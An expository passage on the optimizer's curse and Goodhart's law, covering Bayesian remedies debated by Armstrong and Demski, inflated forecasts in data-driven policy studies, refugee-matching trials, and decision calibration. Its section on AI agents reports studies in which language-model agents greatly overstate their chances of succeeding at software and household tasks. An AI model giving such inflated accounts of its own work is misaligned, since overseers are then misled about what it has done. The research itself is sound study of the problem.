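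Cheng adds that Bayesian updating can also concentrate on processes other than the true one. If the prior gives the true process positive weight, this cannot be certain to happen, because the chance that the true process's posterior weight ever falls to a tenth of its prior weight is at most one in ten. But Cheng's list contains a separate process for every possible sequence of probabilities, which is too many for any prior to give each one positive weight. A prior therefore has to favour some processes before the data arrive, and the true process may not be one of them.

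### The argument that uncertainty defeats Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise it. For example, managers who are rewarded for their company's share price may raise it without improving the company. In AI safety, the worry is that a system will pursue a goal that only approximates what its designers care about, and that the results will get worse as it gets better at optimising.

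One proposed solution is to make the system uncertain about how its measure, or proxy, relates to true value. The argument has five steps:

1. A proxy is an imperfect estimate of true value, so choosing the highest proxy score favours options whose scores are too high.
2. An agent can represent the possible errors by a probability distribution over true values, given the proxy scores.
3. It can then choose the option with the highest posterior mean instead of the highest proxy score.
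4. The expected disappointment of that choice is zero.
5. Therefore the agent will not systematically fall short of its forecasts, however hard it optimises.

Luke Muehlhauser popularised the statistical part in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), relying on Smith and Winkler. He didn't mention Goodhart's law. His example was a charity evaluator who doubts a calculation that assigns astronomical value to reducing risks from AI. He concluded that some scepticism was justified, and that the remedy was to combine the calculation with "an appropriate prior". Commenters immediately asked which prior that would be. One objected that the adjusted estimates were just new estimates, which might limit the bias or hide old mistakes.

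In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) applied the idea to the goals of AI systems. He imagined a robot trying to reach a flag across a room that contains a baby and some vases. If its designers penalise it only for running over the baby, it avoids the baby but crushes the vases. He proposed that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. If it is told that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby, it takes a more careful route around unlabelled objects.

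Armstrong knew that the designers' estimate of their own uncertainty might be wrong. Suppose they first say that people value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, raising the figure each time the robot crushes something they turn out to care about. If the robot models this habit of underestimating, it can raise its own estimate directly to one in three. To do so, its prior must include the possibility that its designers are overconfident.

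His earlier essay, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, gives a numerical example. People care about five known variables and 100 others hidden in a list of 1,000. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a variable raises it from zero to √x. An agent that maximises the average of the five known variables spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14 and leaves the rest at zero. The average over all 105 variables that matter is then only 0.67.

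An agent that maximises the expected average over all 105 variables that matter does better. If every variable takes the same resources to raise, it raises each known variable to 8.2 and each of the 1,000 uncertain ones to 0.8, for an average of 1.17. Since it treats all 1,000 alike, it gets exactly the average it forecast, whichever 100 of them matter.

Armstrong wanted more caution than this, because he thought neglecting even one important thing could ruin the outcome. He therefore defined value as the lowest of the 105 variables, and made some of the unknown ones 40 times as hard to raise. When there are few of these harder variables, the agent mostly neglects them, because there is a reasonable chance that none matters. When there are 40, that chance is below 2%, so the agent raises everything on the list. But it still puts no resources into variables missing from the list, and Armstrong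 acknowledged that compiling such a list would be difficult.

### Demski's objection

Abram Demski once accepted that Bayesian reasoning solves the simplest form of the problem, regressional Goodhart, in which ordinary errors in the proxy cause predictable disappointment. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), partly in response to Armstrong.

He began with the intuition that if optimising one almost-right goal is dangerous, optimising the average of many such goals isn't obviously safe, since the average is also only almost right. It may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but it could eventually fail just as badly.

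Demski's main criticism concerns the word "predictable". If a disappointment counts as predictable only when the agent's own prior predicts it, Bayesian reasoning rules out predictable disappointment by definition. Demski thought this standard too weak and proposed also requiring calibration, meaning that nobody should be able to improve the agent's forecasts by raising or lowering them according to their size. An agent can meet the first standard without being calibrated. The agent betting on the fair coin, for example, can see many of its forecasts turn out too high, update on all of them, and still forecast too high.

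The five-step argument infers observed unbiasedness (step 5) from subjective unbiasedness (step 4). This inference tacitly assumes that the true goal and the data come from the distribution the agent uses. Demski thought it strange to call a prior objectively correct in this sense, especially for a Bayesian, who regards a prior as an opinion.

People often replace the premise with realizability, which requires only that some hypothesis in the prior be correct. Demski thinks even this is too much to assume. An agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so no distribution it can compute will contain a complete description of that world. It's also unclear whether any single function captures human values, or whether the agent's hypotheses would include that function if it existed.

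Another defence is that the prior only has to be broad enough to give the true goal a reasonable weight. Demski replied that the weight determines how the agent trades goals off against each other and doesn't guarantee any goal a share of the outcome. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.3 and rival goals that agree with one another have 0.7. One plan scores 0.6 on every goal, and a second scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on the rivals. The second plan's expected score is 0.7, so the agent chooses it even though it achieves nothing by the true goal. The weight must exceed one half to guarantee that an agent won't sacrifice a goal in this way.

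Demski acknowledged that this worst case exaggerates the danger. Plausible goals should overlap a good deal, because they all fit the same evidence about what people want, so a plan that is terrible for one will often be bad for others. But he saw no proof that they would still overlap under intense optimisation, which might lead to unusual plans that are good for some goals and bad for others.

Demski therefore wanted calibration as a separate requirement. If options with forecasts above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner would lower such forecasts in future. An option forecast at 0.989 could then become its first choice. Such a rule corrects the agent's total scores without explaining what caused the errors, so it is hard to express as an ordinary hypothesis about the world. Demski gave logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical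 statements, as an example of calibrated learning that lacks a satisfying Bayesian account.

A commenter asked why inflated scores matter if the option with the highest score is still the best. Demski agreed that correcting the scores changes no decision if the last step before a choice distorts them all in the same direction without changing their order. But an error earlier in the reasoning can matter. For example, an AI system might have to decide whether to spend resources to keep a category of options available when it has overestimated their value.

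Calibrated learning is limited by its reliance on experience. An agent that has rarely seen a score as high as the current one has little basis for correcting it. Demski's demand therefore does little against extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the agent into unfamiliar situations where the proxy no longer tracks value. It also does not address adversarial Goodhart, in which someone else exploits the proxy. Demski thought that handling this case probably required some randomness in the agent's choices.

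### Armstrong's reply

Replying in the comments, Armstrong conceded that realizability is needed but argued that his own research could secure it. He was defining the desired goal as the output of a procedure applied to evidence about people, so a large enough set of possibilities would include the correct goal by definition. He also argued that the agent need not foresee every future problem. It only needs a goal that lets it recognise a problem when one arises.

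Finally, he said the threshold of one half applies only if the true goal's value is roughly proportional to the resources devoted to it. If losing one crucial thing is catastrophic under the true goal, a smaller weight can protect that thing. If the second plan in the example above scored −10 on the true goal instead of 0, its expected score would fall to −2.3 and the agent would choose the first plan. This protection works only if the agent's hypothesis about the true goal includes the catastrophe at roughly its real size.

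Demski agreed that more assumptions of this kind could help. He still preferred to look for methods that don't require realizability, because an agent may have to use a smaller set of hypotheses and because people don't exactly have a utility function. The two agreed that representing uncertainty reduces the problem, but neither claimed to have shown that it eliminates the problem.

Another commenter expected the agent to protect itself by asking questions. If a plan scored very badly under even one plausible goal, finding out whether that goal was correct would be very valuable. Demski answered that investigation eventually stops being worthwhile or runs out of evidence, and the agent then optimises whatever mixture of goals remains. The commenter also suggested that the true goal need not be in the mixture if some other goal there would rule out every plan that the true goal would rule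 out. But an agent that averages across goals can still choose a plan that scores badly under that other goal if it scores well enough under the rest.

Armstrong made a more limited claim in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He wrote that the Goodhart problem will always remain if the designers leave out a key variable. An AI system whose goal is defined in terms of economic output and human survival will never give any weight to happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong category is also dangerous, for example if the system treats consciousness as one good among many when everything else depends on it. But moderate errors in the numbers, such as how many of the listed variables matter, tend to have small effects.

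He used this to defend averaging over goals against the more cautious policy of maximising the worst score that any possible goal would give. The worst-case policy ignores how likely each goal is, and may give up unlimited value for a tiny chance of improving the lowest score. He argued that anyone with a reason to think this policy safer could build that reason into the probabilities instead. This works only if people can express the reason as a probability, which is easier for a known danger than for one they suspect they have missed.

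### A belief that becomes a new proxy

*AISC team report*, written at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, formalises the dispute and concludes that Bayes beats Goodhart in the following sense. Let V be the true value of each action and U an unbiased proxy for it. Maximising U leads to the optimizer's curse, but maximising E[V | U], calculated with an ideal belief distribution, removes it.

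A real agent can only estimate the ideal distribution, so it maximises a proxy for the ideal expected value, and the original problem recurs one level up. The agent could add a distribution over its possible errors in estimating the first distribution, but it would have to estimate that too. The team hoped that the first level of Bayesian reasoning would reduce the damage, but doubted that further levels would help, since the first estimate should already include everything the agent knows.

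The team acknowledged a gap in its definition of "ideal". In the simplest case, the true values are drawn at random from a known distribution, as with a roll of a die. Outside such cases, the team said it was philosophically confused about what makes a belief ideal and whether each situation has only one ideal belief. The theorem therefore shows what follows from a correct belief, but does not identify what a correct belief about human values would be.

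In one of the team's calculations for agents with the right distribution, each action's proxy score contains normally distributed noise whose size varies at random from action to action. An action's expected true value first rises with its score, then falls back towards the prior mean, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a very noisy measurement than from a very good action.

In a simpler version, true values have a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in nine measurements out of ten and 10 in the rest, and the agent cannot tell which measurements are noisier. The correct forecast is 1.84 for an action that scores 2, but only 0.05 for one that scores 5. An agent that has never considered the noisier kind of measurement would forecast 4.95 for the action that scores 5 and choose it.

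Now suppose the agent does allow for noisy measurements but thinks that only one in a thousand is of that kind, a hundred times too few. It would forecast 0.27 for the score of 5, not far from the correct 0.05. This agrees with Armstrong's view that leaving out a possibility does far more harm than getting its probability wrong. It also depends on the noisy measurements being so different from the others that a single score gives them away. (The team also simulated agents with mistaken beliefs, and found that the Goodhart effect returned.)

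### Whether a usable prior exists

The hardest cases are those in which nobody can say what a reasonable prior would look like. Chris Smith, who had worked as a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this problem in an April 2019 essay that the Effective Altruism Forum lists under *Optimizer's curse*. He accepted the mathematics of the Bayesian remedy but argued that the remedy is often unrealistic when uncertainty is large and poorly understood, because the data needed to justify a prior do not exist. He also argued that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

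One of Chris Smith's examples was mass treatment for intestinal worms in places where most infections are light and seldom cause obvious symptoms. The estimate of a high benefit came from a study in a very different place, with heavier infections and more kinds of worm, and GiveWell adjusted it using a series of discounts and assumptions. Smith didn't think anyone could make this kind of extrapolation reliably, and he worried about the optimizer's curse when evaluators choose among such estimates.

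He recommended favouring options that look good under several models, gathering more information, and relying more on critical judgement. One critic replied that the curse affects this approach too. Someone who picks the option that looks good under the largest number of models will tend to pick one for which that number is too high.

The same critic argued that every way of forming beliefs rests on unproven assumptions, and that a vague prior can be too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic. He asked for advice that would apply to an evaluator picking the best charity but not to one picking charities at random. This is a fair challenge, since much of Chris Smith's advice, such as learning more and comparing models, would help both. But the choice of prior matters more under selection, as Dawid pointed out, so the evaluator picking the best charity has more reason to check it.

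Another commenter defended Chris Smith by pointing out that the Bayesian guarantee holds for every prior, right or wrong, and illustrated this with coins. To add numbers to the example, suppose an agent wants the coin most likely to land heads. It knows that one coin lands heads 70% of the time. It also has thirty fair coins, but it doesn't know they are fair and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely for each. It flips each of the thirty coins three times.

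If a coin lands heads three times, the agent forecasts an 80% chance of heads for it, which is higher than the known 70% chance for the better coin. With thirty fair coins, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them does this. The agent therefore nearly always picks a fair coin and expects heads 80% of the time, when the true chance is 50%. It picks the better coin less often than it would by choosing at random.

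The critic answered that the example relies on information the agent doesn't have, since anyone who knew that the coins were fair would have used a prior of 50%. That is correct, and it is also the commenter's point, because a real evaluator doesn't have that information either. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats this as the usual situation. People express their ignorance with priors that are flatter and wider than the true distribution, so the Bayesian procedure doesn't remove all of the curse.

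The results of the tosses contain evidence of the mistake. If the prior were right, about fifteen of the thirty coins would give three identical results. With fair coins, only about seven or eight will. An agent with a hierarchical prior would learn from this that the coins are more alike than it had assumed, and would lower its forecast for the lucky ones. The charity evaluator, however, may have only a few comparable programmes to learn from and, as Chris Smith noted, has rarely been able to find out whether its most uncertain choices turned out well.

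A GiveWell staff member, answering a question about the essay, wrote that the organisation had spent time the year before looking for a way to adjust its models for the curse but had found nothing promising. Instead, it had asked an adviser to independently reassess the evidence on deworming, consulted researchers who doubted the benefits, and paid for new studies that might prove its conclusions wrong.

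## Evidence that accurate models overpromise on the actions they choose

Charity evaluators have few past results to learn from, but many firms, hospitals and public agencies have records of thousands of earlier decisions. Researchers fit a statistical model to such records and use it to design a better policy, a rule that assigns each person or case an action, such as a drug dose or a discount. They then report the gain they expect from the policy. The optimizer's curse can inflate this forecast because they used the model to choose the policy.

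Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined how researchers calculate the improvements they report from optimised decisions. They found 875 papers in a keyword search of ten years of *Management Science*, used a language model to narrow these to 111 based on titles and abstracts, and read the 111 in full. In 55 of them, researchers had estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. In 53 of those 55, they calculated the improvement with the same kind of model they had used to choose the policy, including 35 in which they used the same fitted model. Only nine of the 55 papers included a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation.

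The search was more likely to find papers with a gain reported in the abstract, so 53 out of 55 does not estimate the rate for the whole field. But a manager looking for a policy to adopt would probably read the same papers.

### Four reasons for trusting the forecast

Many of the 53 papers did not defend the practice at all. Bastani and colleagues sorted the defences they did find into four:

- The model is accurate, stable and calibrated. It predicts well on data held back from the fitting, and it changes little when researchers refit it to part of the data. Accuracy was the commonest defence, with 25 papers citing it, against 19 for stability and 7 for calibration.
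- Chance decided who received which action in the past, so hidden differences between people cannot distort the comparison.
- The family of models is rich enough to include the true process, which is the realizability assumption again.
- One part of the data chooses the policy, and a separate model fitted to another part evaluates it. Four papers did this.

A model can meet all four conditions and still err in the same direction every time about actions that few people in the records received. Bastani and colleagues built two examples to prove this. Together the conditions look sufficient because a model's forecast for a policy will be right on average if its errors average zero for every action and it was not used to choose the policy.

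### A straight line and a toxic dose

The first example concerns misspecification. To make it concrete, suppose a drug's benefit rises in proportion to the dose and reaches 10 at 99% of the maximum dose. Beyond that point the drug is toxic, and its benefit drops to zero at the maximum. Researchers with unlimited data from patients who received random doses fit a straight line that starts from zero benefit at zero dose.

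The best-fitting line rises to a predicted benefit of 9.95 at the maximum dose, so the researchers recommend that dose, but patients who take it get no benefit. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in benefit, which is excellent by the usual measure. With unlimited data, any half of the dataset gives the same line, so a second model fitted to fresh data would make the same forecast.

Bastani and colleagues also count the line as calibrated, but it is calibrated only on a coarse check. Among patients in the top tenth of doses, the average forecast is 9.45, close to the average benefit of 9.09. In the top hundredth, the average forecast is 9.90 and the average benefit is only 5. A careful researcher with unlimited data could find this gap, but a sample of 300 patients would have only about three in the top hundredth.

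### Ridge regression as a Bayesian chooser

The other example meets all four conditions, including realizability. It relies on regularisation, which pulls a model's estimates towards zero to keep the model from fitting noise.

Suppose an agency places refugees in town A or town B, and 99% of past refugees went to B. Each refugee has a score x, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In either town, the outcome is x plus noise with a standard deviation of one, so placement makes no difference. The model has one coefficient for the score, whose true value is 1, and another for any extra effect of the score in town B, whose true value is 0.

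Since nearly everyone went to B, the data show that the two coefficients add up to about 1 but give little information about how that total is divided. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 1 for coefficients of 1 and 0 but only 0.5 for two halves, so the penalty pulls the estimates towards the halves. The fitted model then implies that a low score does less harm in town A. The resulting policy sends everyone with a negative score to A and everyone else to B, and the model forecasts a gain that does not exist.

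With 10,000 past refugees and a penalty weight of 0.1, the fitted coefficients are about 0.50 and 0.45, and the forecast gain is 0.18. The shrinkage adds less than half a percent to the average squared prediction error. A new sample of 10,000 would give almost the same coefficients and therefore almost the same false gain.

This is also an example of a Bayesian agent. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

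(1/n) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

where n is the number of observations and λ is the penalty weight. Now take a Bayesian who believes that the noise has variance σ² and gives each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². The Bayesian's posterior is proportional to

exp[ −(sum of squared prediction errors)/(2σ²) − (sum of squared coefficients)/(2τ²) ]

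Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ²/n gives the ridge expression, apart from a constant, with λ = σ²/(nτ²). The ridge solution is therefore the peak of this posterior, which is also its mean because the posterior is normal. Each forecast is a weighted sum of coefficients, so it is a posterior mean too.

An agent with this prior expects no disappointment, but its average disappointment is 0.18 when the true coefficients are fixed at 1 and 0, as they are in the example. Similarly, the Bayesian who faced Smith and Winkler's three worthless options expected no disappointment but was disappointed on average.

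The prior in this example is also extreme. With λ at 0.1, n at 10,000 and a noise variance of one, τ² is 0.001, so the prior's standard deviation is about 0.03. The true coefficient of 1 is about 32 standard deviations from the prior's centre. In every case the formal proof covers, the distance is at least 249 standard deviations. As the amount of data grows in the proof, the share of refugees in town A shrinks and the implied prior narrows. If the share and the prior were fixed, the false gain would fade as data accumulated, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it disappears in the limit when the model family contains the truth.

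A Bayesian with a prior variance of 1 would use a penalty weight of 0.0001. It would forecast a gain of about 0.03, mostly because of noise in the outcomes of the 100 refugees who went to town A, but its actual gain would also be zero.

The guarantee for a Bayesian whose prior is right holds on average over that prior, not for each possible truth, so the study doesn't refute it. Bastani and colleagues instead require the true gain to fall inside the reported confidence interval with high probability in the actual world. A ridge penalty gives little reason to expect that. People usually choose the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best, so the prior it implies may not match anyone's beliefs about towns or refugees.

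For a Bayesian with the right prior, splitting the data would make the forecast worse. Suppose three options have true values with variance 1, and an agent measures each option twice with noise of variance 1. If the agent chooses by the first measurements, it gets 0.60 on average. But if it then forecasts from the second measurement alone, halving it as its prior requires, its average forecast is only 0.30. The forecast is too low because it ignores the first measurement, which was evidence that the option was good.

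### Where the data are and where the choices go

In both constructions, a test of accuracy averages the model's errors over the actions in the records, while disappointment averages them over the actions that the policy chooses. In the drug example, 1% of patients in the records received a dose in the toxic range, but the policy gives everyone such a dose. In the refugee example, 1% of past refugees went to town A, but the policy sends half of the new refugees there.

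Ordinary diagnostics can miss an overestimate in that 1% because it barely affects the average, but an optimiser selects for it. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. With little data, the model is so unstable that nobody trusts it, and with a great deal, researchers can check the policy directly against outcomes. With a medium amount, the model passes its tests, but there are too few outcomes from the chosen actions to show that it is wrong.

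### A simulation in which placement made no difference

Refugee matching is a real problem of this intermediate size. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed an algorithm that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each available location, then fills the places to maximise predicted employment. They and another group used the model-based method to estimate gains of 22% to 75% over existing practice.

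Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American data with 43 locations, copying the published distributions of age, education, origin and other characteristics. They set each refugee's chance of employment to the average of a number for the refugee and a number for the location. If two refugees swap places, one gains exactly what the other loses, so with every location full, no policy could do better than random placement.

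In each run they trained a model on 33,000 refugees and used it to place 1,000 new ones. The estimated employment gain was around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 work. The estimates from a penalised regression and a set of random forests were smaller but equally false. The order of the three changed under other settings, so the researchers warn against treating the result as a ranking of models.

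A popular safeguard is to refit the model to many resampled copies of the training data and evaluate the same placement with each version. This did not help the regression, whose errors stayed the same across copies. It reduced the false gain for the boosted trees, but what remained was large. It removed most of the error for the random forests, although in other versions of the simulation their errors were sizeable in both directions.

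One method, inverse probability weighting, had no bias. It uses only the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely, and needs no model of employment. But few refugees meet that condition (about 23 of the 1,000 new refugees if all 43 locations were equally likely), so the estimates varied too much from run to run to be useful.

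The simulation shows that the usual evaluation would have shown a large gain even if there had been none. It doesn't show that real refugee matching fails, and Bastani and colleagues say so. It also doesn't test a Bayesian decision-maker, since none of the three models started from a prior that anyone had tried to get right.

### What happened with real refugees

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind the matching algorithms before releasing their paper. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) with estimates that do not depend on the model alone. They used records from a large American resettlement agency that had placed refugees without regard to their job prospects. They applied both inverse probability weighting and an augmented version, which starts with the model's forecast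 and corrects it using the outcomes of refugees whose actual placements match the algorithm's. The table gives the estimated gains over an employment rate of about 34%, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and method of placement | Model's own forecast | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 models, all refugees placed together | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
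| Newer Bayesian models, all placed together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer Bayesian models, placed as they arrive | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

The model's forecast was above the weighted estimate in four of the ten combinations of data and settings they tried, and below it in the other six. They concluded that their results showed no sign of the winner's curse.

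That conclusion is fair, but the intervals are very wide. In the first row, the data are compatible with a gain twice as large as the forecast and with no gain at all. The ten combinations also share many of the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate studies would be. Bastani and colleagues described this difficulty with medium-sized data, and here it prevents either side from settling the question.

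The researchers suggest that their models may have avoided the curse by shrinking differences between locations too much, which would make the forecasts too low and offset the effect of selection. They add that the newer models are Bayesian and that posterior means are "Bayes-unbiased", their term for subjectively unbiased, but that how reliable the estimates are depends on having a reasonable prior.

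A randomised trial gives better evidence, because it measures what the policy delivers. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 cases, mostly individuals and some families, that the Swiss government placed between January 2020 and June 2023. For each case, the trial randomly assigned the placement officer to see either the algorithm's recommendation or one drawn at random under the same quotas. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation had been shown. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero.

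For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points and the trial found 3.9, a difference well within the margin of error. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the trial found no detectable effect in either year. The early models were trained on labour market data from before the pandemic. Among the cantons they ranked highest, a better rank was no longer associated with more employment.

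Unlike the failure in the simulation, this one arose because the true process changed after the model had learned it. Even a model that was unbiased in its original setting could therefore have overpromised. The algorithm also could not correct itself quickly, because each outcome it learned from took three years to observe.

An earlier Swiss forecast, based on records for 1999 to 2013, predicted a gain of 11 points in employment at the end of the third year. The gain in the trial was 4.6 points. Not all of the difference is disappointment, because the forecast assumed that the algorithm could place a full year's arrivals at once and send nationalities where they did best. In the trial, it had to place cases one at a time and spread each group of nationalities evenly. Still, a government that had adopted the policy because of the forecast would have received less than half the predicted gain.

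### AI agents that forecast their own success

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. They can also state how likely they are to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with results on 100 software tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks usually require changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the files but not run code. The table gives averages over the tasks.

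| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After seeing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Only one of these twelve forecasts was too low. Before any work began, the forecasts for Gemini 3 Pro averaged 99%.

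The forecasts were also poor at distinguishing successes from failures. When a successful attempt and a failed one were picked at random, the forecasts made after the work was finished ranked the successful one higher 58% of the time for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. Random guessing would give 50%. The forecasts made beforehand did slightly better for all three models, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

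In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models tended to overestimate less, but the other two families showed no trend with capability.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on two sets of command-line agent tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The smaller Tmax-9B overestimated by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

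*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks. Before any special training, the model completed about 20% of them. In one check on 64 tasks, it forecast exactly a 50% chance of success before the first step every time. When it made several attempts at the same task, the number of steps it had taken predicted success better than its stated confidence did.

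None of these systems is an exact Bayesian, so their failures do not count against the theorem about posterior means. A Bayesian's forecast depends on its information, not on how a question is worded. But when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs in the finished work, the average forecasts fell by up to 15 points, though the work was the same. A Bayesian also expects its later forecasts to equal its present one on average, since it has already allowed for any change it can foresee. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of attempts, and it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

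In all four studies, the researchers assigned the tasks, so the gaps measure general overconfidence, like the optimism that Vilkkumaa and Liesiö added to every estimate, and not the further error that comes from choosing. That error could be large where forecasts vary widely but predict success poorly. Suppose an agent's forecasts average 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and are unrelated to whether it succeeds, which it does 35% of the time. On assigned tasks, it falls short by 38 points. If it could instead pick the task with the highest forecast from each set of three, the forecasts for its chosen tasks would average about 86% and it would still succeed 35% of the time, a shortfall of 51 points. If the forecasts predicted success to some extent, choosing would also raise the success rate, and the shortfall could be smaller.

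## Methods that guarantee forecasts for chosen actions

An agent that overrates the actions it chooses may be able to correct this without a better prior. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods whose guarantees hold under the true process, whatever the agent believes. Some adjust forecasts until they match outcomes for each action, some add a margin of caution, and others test or correct the forecast after the agent chooses. Instead of a prior, most of these methods need data from the process in which the agent will act.

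### Decision calibration

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a patient has eczema, a fungal infection or merely dry skin. A steroid cream relieves eczema (a gain of 1), worsens a fungal infection (a loss of 1) and does nothing for dry skin. Its side effects cost 0.1 for every patient who uses it. The model sorts patients into four groups of equal size:

| Group | Forecast chance of eczema / infection | Actual share with eczema / infection | Forecast gain from the cream | Actual gain from the cream |
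|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% / 20% | 30% / 10% | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 20% / 40% | 10% / 50% | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| C | 40% / 20% | 30% / 30% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | 40% / 40% | 50% / 30% | −0.1 | +0.1 |

This model is perfectly calibrated by the usual test. Of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of eczema, 40% have eczema, and the same is true of every other probability it gives for every condition. But a doctor who relies on it prescribes the cream only to group C, expecting an average gain of 0.1 per patient, when the actual result is an average loss of 0.1.

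Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a kind of calibration that rules this out. Let p̂ be the model's forecast for a patient, Y the patient's true condition, and Ŷ a condition drawn at random from the forecast. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of each action under each condition, and a decision rule δ picks an action from the forecast. The model is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

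average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))

for every loss in the set and every rule that minimises the forecast value of some loss in the set. The left side is the loss that the forecasts imply, and the right side is the loss that occurs.

Under this definition, a doctor whose loss is in the set can calculate her average loss in advance, and she can't do better by adopting a rule designed for another loss in the set. The second guarantee follows from the first, because her actual loss under either rule equals her forecast loss, and her forecast loss is no higher under her own rule than under the other.

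To achieve this, Zhao and colleagues start with any model and a set of cases with known outcomes:

1. Search for the decision rule that exposes the largest errors, after averaging the errors separately over the patients who receive each action.
2. For each action, shift the forecasts of those patients by their average error.
3. Repeat until no rule exposes an error above a chosen tolerance.

In the example, a correction for the doctor's own rule changes group C's forecast to 30% for each disease, and she stops prescribing the cream. Groups A and D still miss a treatment that would help them. The search finds more errors if it covers more rules. For instance, a rule that picks out patients with probable dry skin would isolate group A, where eczema is more common than forecast.

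The data needed to calibrate the complete list of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. Zhao and colleagues proved that if decision-makers choose from a limited number of actions, the data requirement grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and conditions. Searching for the worst rule is still hard. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, and Zhao and colleagues used an approximate search.

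They tested decision calibration on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, using a neural network that was about 90% accurate. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the true loss was generally much greater than the forecast loss before recalibration, and the two almost matched afterwards. With 500 randomly generated loss functions and three actions, about five rounds of correction were enough. The method also helped on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, but with 1,000 categories the benefit was smaller and the corrections were more likely to fit noise. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) reduced losses on ImageNet further by adding a step after decision calibration to reconcile models that disagree.

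The guarantee applies to the average over a population, so the hospital cannot promise it to an individual patient. It also doesn't cover a doctor who uses information about the patient besides the forecast. As with ordinary calibration, a model can satisfy the guarantee by forecasting the overall frequencies for everyone, which doesn't help anyone choose.

### A margin of caution

Another approach is to make forecasts pessimistic enough that they are rarely too optimistic. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) define out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that the true expected cost of the chosen decision exceeds its predicted cost. This is a disappointment rate measured against true expected cost instead of a single outcome. They prefer it to average error because underestimating cost does more harm than overestimating it.

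Plain averages perform badly by this standard. Even for one fixed decision, the true cost exceeds the sample average about half the time, however large the sample. Choosing the option with the best estimate makes disappointment more likely. With the three worthless options, for example, the highest estimate was too high seven times in eight.

The remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which plans for the worst distribution that is still plausible given the data. Suppose one of d scenarios will occur, and the agent has T independent past observations of which scenario occurred.

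1. The agent records the frequency of each scenario.
2. It collects every probability distribution whose distance from those frequencies is at most r. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the sum over all scenarios of f × ln(f/p), where f is a scenario's recorded frequency and p is its probability under the distribution.
3. It predicts each decision's cost as the highest expected cost under any distribution in that collection.
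4. It picks the decision with the lowest predicted cost.

Whatever the true distribution, the out-of-sample disappointment is then at most

(T + 1)^d × e^(−rT)

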